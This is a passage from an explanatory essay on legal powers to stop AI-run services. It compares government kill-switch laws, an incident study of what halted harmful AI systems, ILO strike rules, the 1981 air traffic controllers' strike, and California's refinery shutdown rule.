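The proportion depends partly on how Perez counts. The forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting those thirteen as one would make the result seven out of 28, or 25% instead of 17.5%. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so it largely omits California's power to suspend a robotaxi company's permit. Transport and energy regulators can often stop an unsafe operator whatever technology it uses, so the law on stopping AI-run services is probably more extensive than the law on stopping AI itself.

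### What stopped 241 harmful systems

In his second study, Perez examined what had happened in practice. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez fixed the questions beforehand and settled disagreements by rules that he registered before applying them to the whole set. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

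| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **Nothing stopped the system** | **972** |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the authority to require its use | 506 |
| Nobody had built the technology | 126 |
| **Something stopped the system** | **241** |
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
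| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked | 32 |

A built-in technical stop, the nearest thing to a kill switch, was the least common way of stopping a system. Of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but missing, 80% lacked legal authority. But of the 64 cases involving physical harm, only 13 lacked authority, and the rest lacked technology. Authority was also missing in only 5 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted with little supervision. These systems are closer to the AI that might run a railway or a water supply, though the numbers are small. A new legal power to order a stop would be of little use where the technology to carry it out is missing.

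The two models that classified the incidents agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of them, but on whether a stop would have been possible in only about 60%. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. He also chose to count incidents involving deepfakes and similar content as a lack of authority, although nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. A reader who disagreed would move many of the 506 cases to the row below.

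The overall figure of 80% can also mislead. It includes harms that were over before anyone could act, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, because the study does not count withdrawing a system afterwards as a stop. Stops that quietly prevent harm rarely make the news, so few reach the database. The study also has no category for workers who refuse to run a system, so it cannot show whether they are better or worse at stopping AI than companies and courts.

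### Which strikes a government may ban

Laws on kill switches mainly address the harm an AI does while it runs, whereas strike laws mainly address the harm caused by stopping a service. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, accepts a ban on strikes in an essential service only if an interruption would endanger the life, personal safety or health of some or all of the population. Its *Compilation of Decisions of the Committee on Freedom of Association* (2018) gives examples from past complaints.

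| Service | Essential under the test | Not normally essential |
|---|---|---|
| Food | School meals | Farming, food supply and distribution |
| Transport | Air traffic control | Railways, city transport, ports, airline pilots |
| Communications | Telephones | Post, radio and television |
| Power | Electricity | Oil, and the production and distribution of fuel |

Food supply is presumably not classed as essential because most people can eat from shops and cupboards for a few days, while a hospital patient may not survive a few minutes without electricity. The committee accepts that a non-essential service can become essential if a strike lasts long enough or spreads far enough. In some cases where a ban would go too far, a government can require strikers to maintain a minimum service. If it bans strikes, it should give workers quick and impartial arbitration instead.

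Replacing workers with AI does not change the test for whether a service is essential, but it may add to the list of services that meet it. If a region's hospitals and power grid relied on one data centre, its government could argue that a strike by the centre's technicians would endanger lives. Dependence on AI would then be a reason to take away the right to strike from the few people who could still stop these services.

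Strikers can also face a stricter duty to maintain service than a government ordering a shutdown. In a hospital strike, they may have to keep emergency care going. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could shut down a model that hospitals use, with no duty to arrange a minimum service, provided the order was proportionate to the incident. If strike limits are meant to protect patients, it is hard to see why they should apply only when workers interrupt care.

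### The air traffic controllers, 1981

Under American law, it is a crime for federal employees to strike. On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 air traffic controllers walked out anyway, demanding higher pay, a shorter working week and better pensions. Unlike private-sector workers, they could not lawfully bargain over pay, because Congress set it. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. The government dismissed the 11,345 who did not and barred them from working as controllers again, a ban that lasted until 1993. In October it stripped their union of the right to represent controllers.

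The Federal Aviation Administration had prepared by planning to reduce traffic. At the busiest airports, airlines at first had to cancel about half of their peak-hour flights. Roughly 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers ran what was left:

3,000 + 2,000 + 900 = 5,900 people

The replacements were covering for a workforce of about 17,000, yet airlines were soon flying about three-quarters of their normal schedule. They worked long hours, and the authorities restricted small private aircraft. Recruiting and training a new workforce took years.

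The ban on strikes by US federal employees did not prevent the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, but it let Reagan's government dismiss the strikers. The government could carry out that threat because it had replacements: supervisors who had been controllers, and military staff who already did similar work. In Northern Ireland in 1974, soldiers could not have replaced the power-station engineers. Reagan's government could also reduce the work by cancelling flights, whereas a power grid is harder to run at half capacity. AI that could direct aircraft would make such a dismissal even easier, because it would not get tired.

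Britain loosened its strike laws in December 2025, when the Employment Rights Act 2025 repealed the Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023. The 2023 act had allowed ministers to set a minimum level of service during strikes in transport, health and some other services. Employers could then name the staff who had to work.

### Workers who may refuse, and workers who may shut down

In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that lets workers refuse dangerous work only if there is no time to get the danger dealt with in the usual way. The case began in July 1974, when a foreman at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio told two maintenance workers to go out onto a wire-mesh screen about twenty feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through the mesh to his death twelve days earlier. The two workers refused, and the company reprimanded them and sent them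 home without pay for the rest of the shift.

The rule protects people who refuse to risk their own lives. It gave the two men no power to make Whirlpool repair the screen or keep others off it, and it would help someone supervising an AI-run service even less. A technician who believes that an AI is about to cut off a city's water is probably safe at a desk, so the rule would probably not protect them if they refused to work.

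California has gone further for oil refineries. Perez explains that any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The rule followed an accident in August 2012 at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, where a crew tried to deal with a leaking pipe while the unit was still running. The pipe ruptured, and a cloud of vapour surrounded nineteen workers before it caught fire. All of them escaped, but around 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment.

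This right combines features of both kinds of stop. The operator uses an engineered shutdown, but the decision depends on a trained person who is at work and has the authority to make it. The operator doesn't need other workers to agree, and can act on a danger to the public. An AI-run waterworks could adopt the same rule, letting a supervisor switch the AI off without asking a manager. A supervisor might misuse this power in a pay dispute, but would have to identify a hazard, which investigators could check later.

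Staff who have the authority to order a stop may still not use it. Chevron already had a policy that let staff stop unsafe work, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that they were reluctant to use it. The authority would also disappear if the owner automated the last operator's job, unless the law required someone to be on duty.

Staff at AI companies have weaker rights. California and Connecticut protect safety staff at the developers of the most advanced models if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but stopping the danger still depends on someone else deciding to act.

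### Are governments taking over the power to stop?

The evidence is mixed on whether these laws form a single trend, in which governments seek new powers to order stops while limiting workers' power to cause them.

| Place | Government power to stop AI | Workers' power to stop a service |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A bill is in committee | A ban on strikes by federal staff long predates modern AI |
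| California | The governor vetoed a bill requiring a shutdown capability in 2024 | Refinery operators gained the authority to order shutdowns in 2017 |
| Britain | Sobel's amendment failed | Parliament repealed the minimum-service law in 2025 |
| Vietnam | Agencies gained the power to suspend AI systems in 2026 | Strikes that threaten security, public order or health are illegal |

Vietnam fits the description best, but its limits on strikes are older than its AI law. Britain has done the opposite on both. The American proposal and ban come from different disputes decades apart, and nothing here suggests that one government planned the two together.

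Workers could lose their leverage without anyone planning it, even in a country that never restricted strikes. Automation may remove the workers who could halt a service, as it did in telephone exchanges, while lawmakers create a shutdown switch for someone else to use.

There is a reasonable case for letting ministers, rather than unions, decide when to stop an essential service. The public needs protection from interruptions, and a minister who answers to voters may be a better judge of when to stop the electricity than a union in a pay dispute. Northern Ireland's power workers, for example, helped to bring down a government that an elected assembly supported. A minister can also act on secret intelligence that a control-room supervisor will not see.

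The objection is that one authority then holds every stop, and nobody can act if it is mistaken or has an interest in the harm. Suppose that each person or body with the power to stop a service fails to use it in 30% of the emergencies that call for it, and has a 5% chance each year of using it without good reason. If they decide independently and any one of them can stop the service, then:

| Who can stop it | Emergencies in which nobody acts | Chance of an unjustified stop each year |
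|---|---|---|
| One authority | 30% | 5% |
| Two | 9% | 9.8% |
| Three | 2.7% | 14.3% |

With these invented percentages, adding a second authority prevents most missed stops but nearly doubles the risk of a needless one. It is also hard to make the two authorities independent. Two ministries that rely on the same AI company's report may make the same mistake, just as two valves in a chemical plant may fail from the same corrosion. Staff who watch the service themselves may be a more useful second check than another ministry. A good manual fallback makes a needless stop much less harmful, so more people can safely be given the power to order a stop.

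Misuse is a problem even with simple switches. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. London lets anyone stop an escalator in an emergency but can fine people who do so when there is no emergency. Perez wants each AI stop command to be authenticated so that an impostor cannot use it.

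Authentication does not prevent misuse by the government itself. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government issued a genuine order to internet companies to disconnect. The companies were able to obey, and most of the country was offline for about five days. Perez proposes that emergency orders on AI should state their reasons, affect other users as little as possible, expire after a short time unless the government shows a fresh need, and be open to prompt review. Those limits would make a long shutdown harder to justify, but a five-day shutdown might end before a court ruled on it.

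They would not help if a government refused to order a stop. If a federal agency used AI to run a harmful service, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the two officials the bill requires the Secretary to consult would all work for the same president as the agency. The agency's staff could not lawfully strike. They could resign, but the agency could replace them or let the AI carry on without them. A refinery-style rule would at least give the operator on duty the authority to shut the service down.
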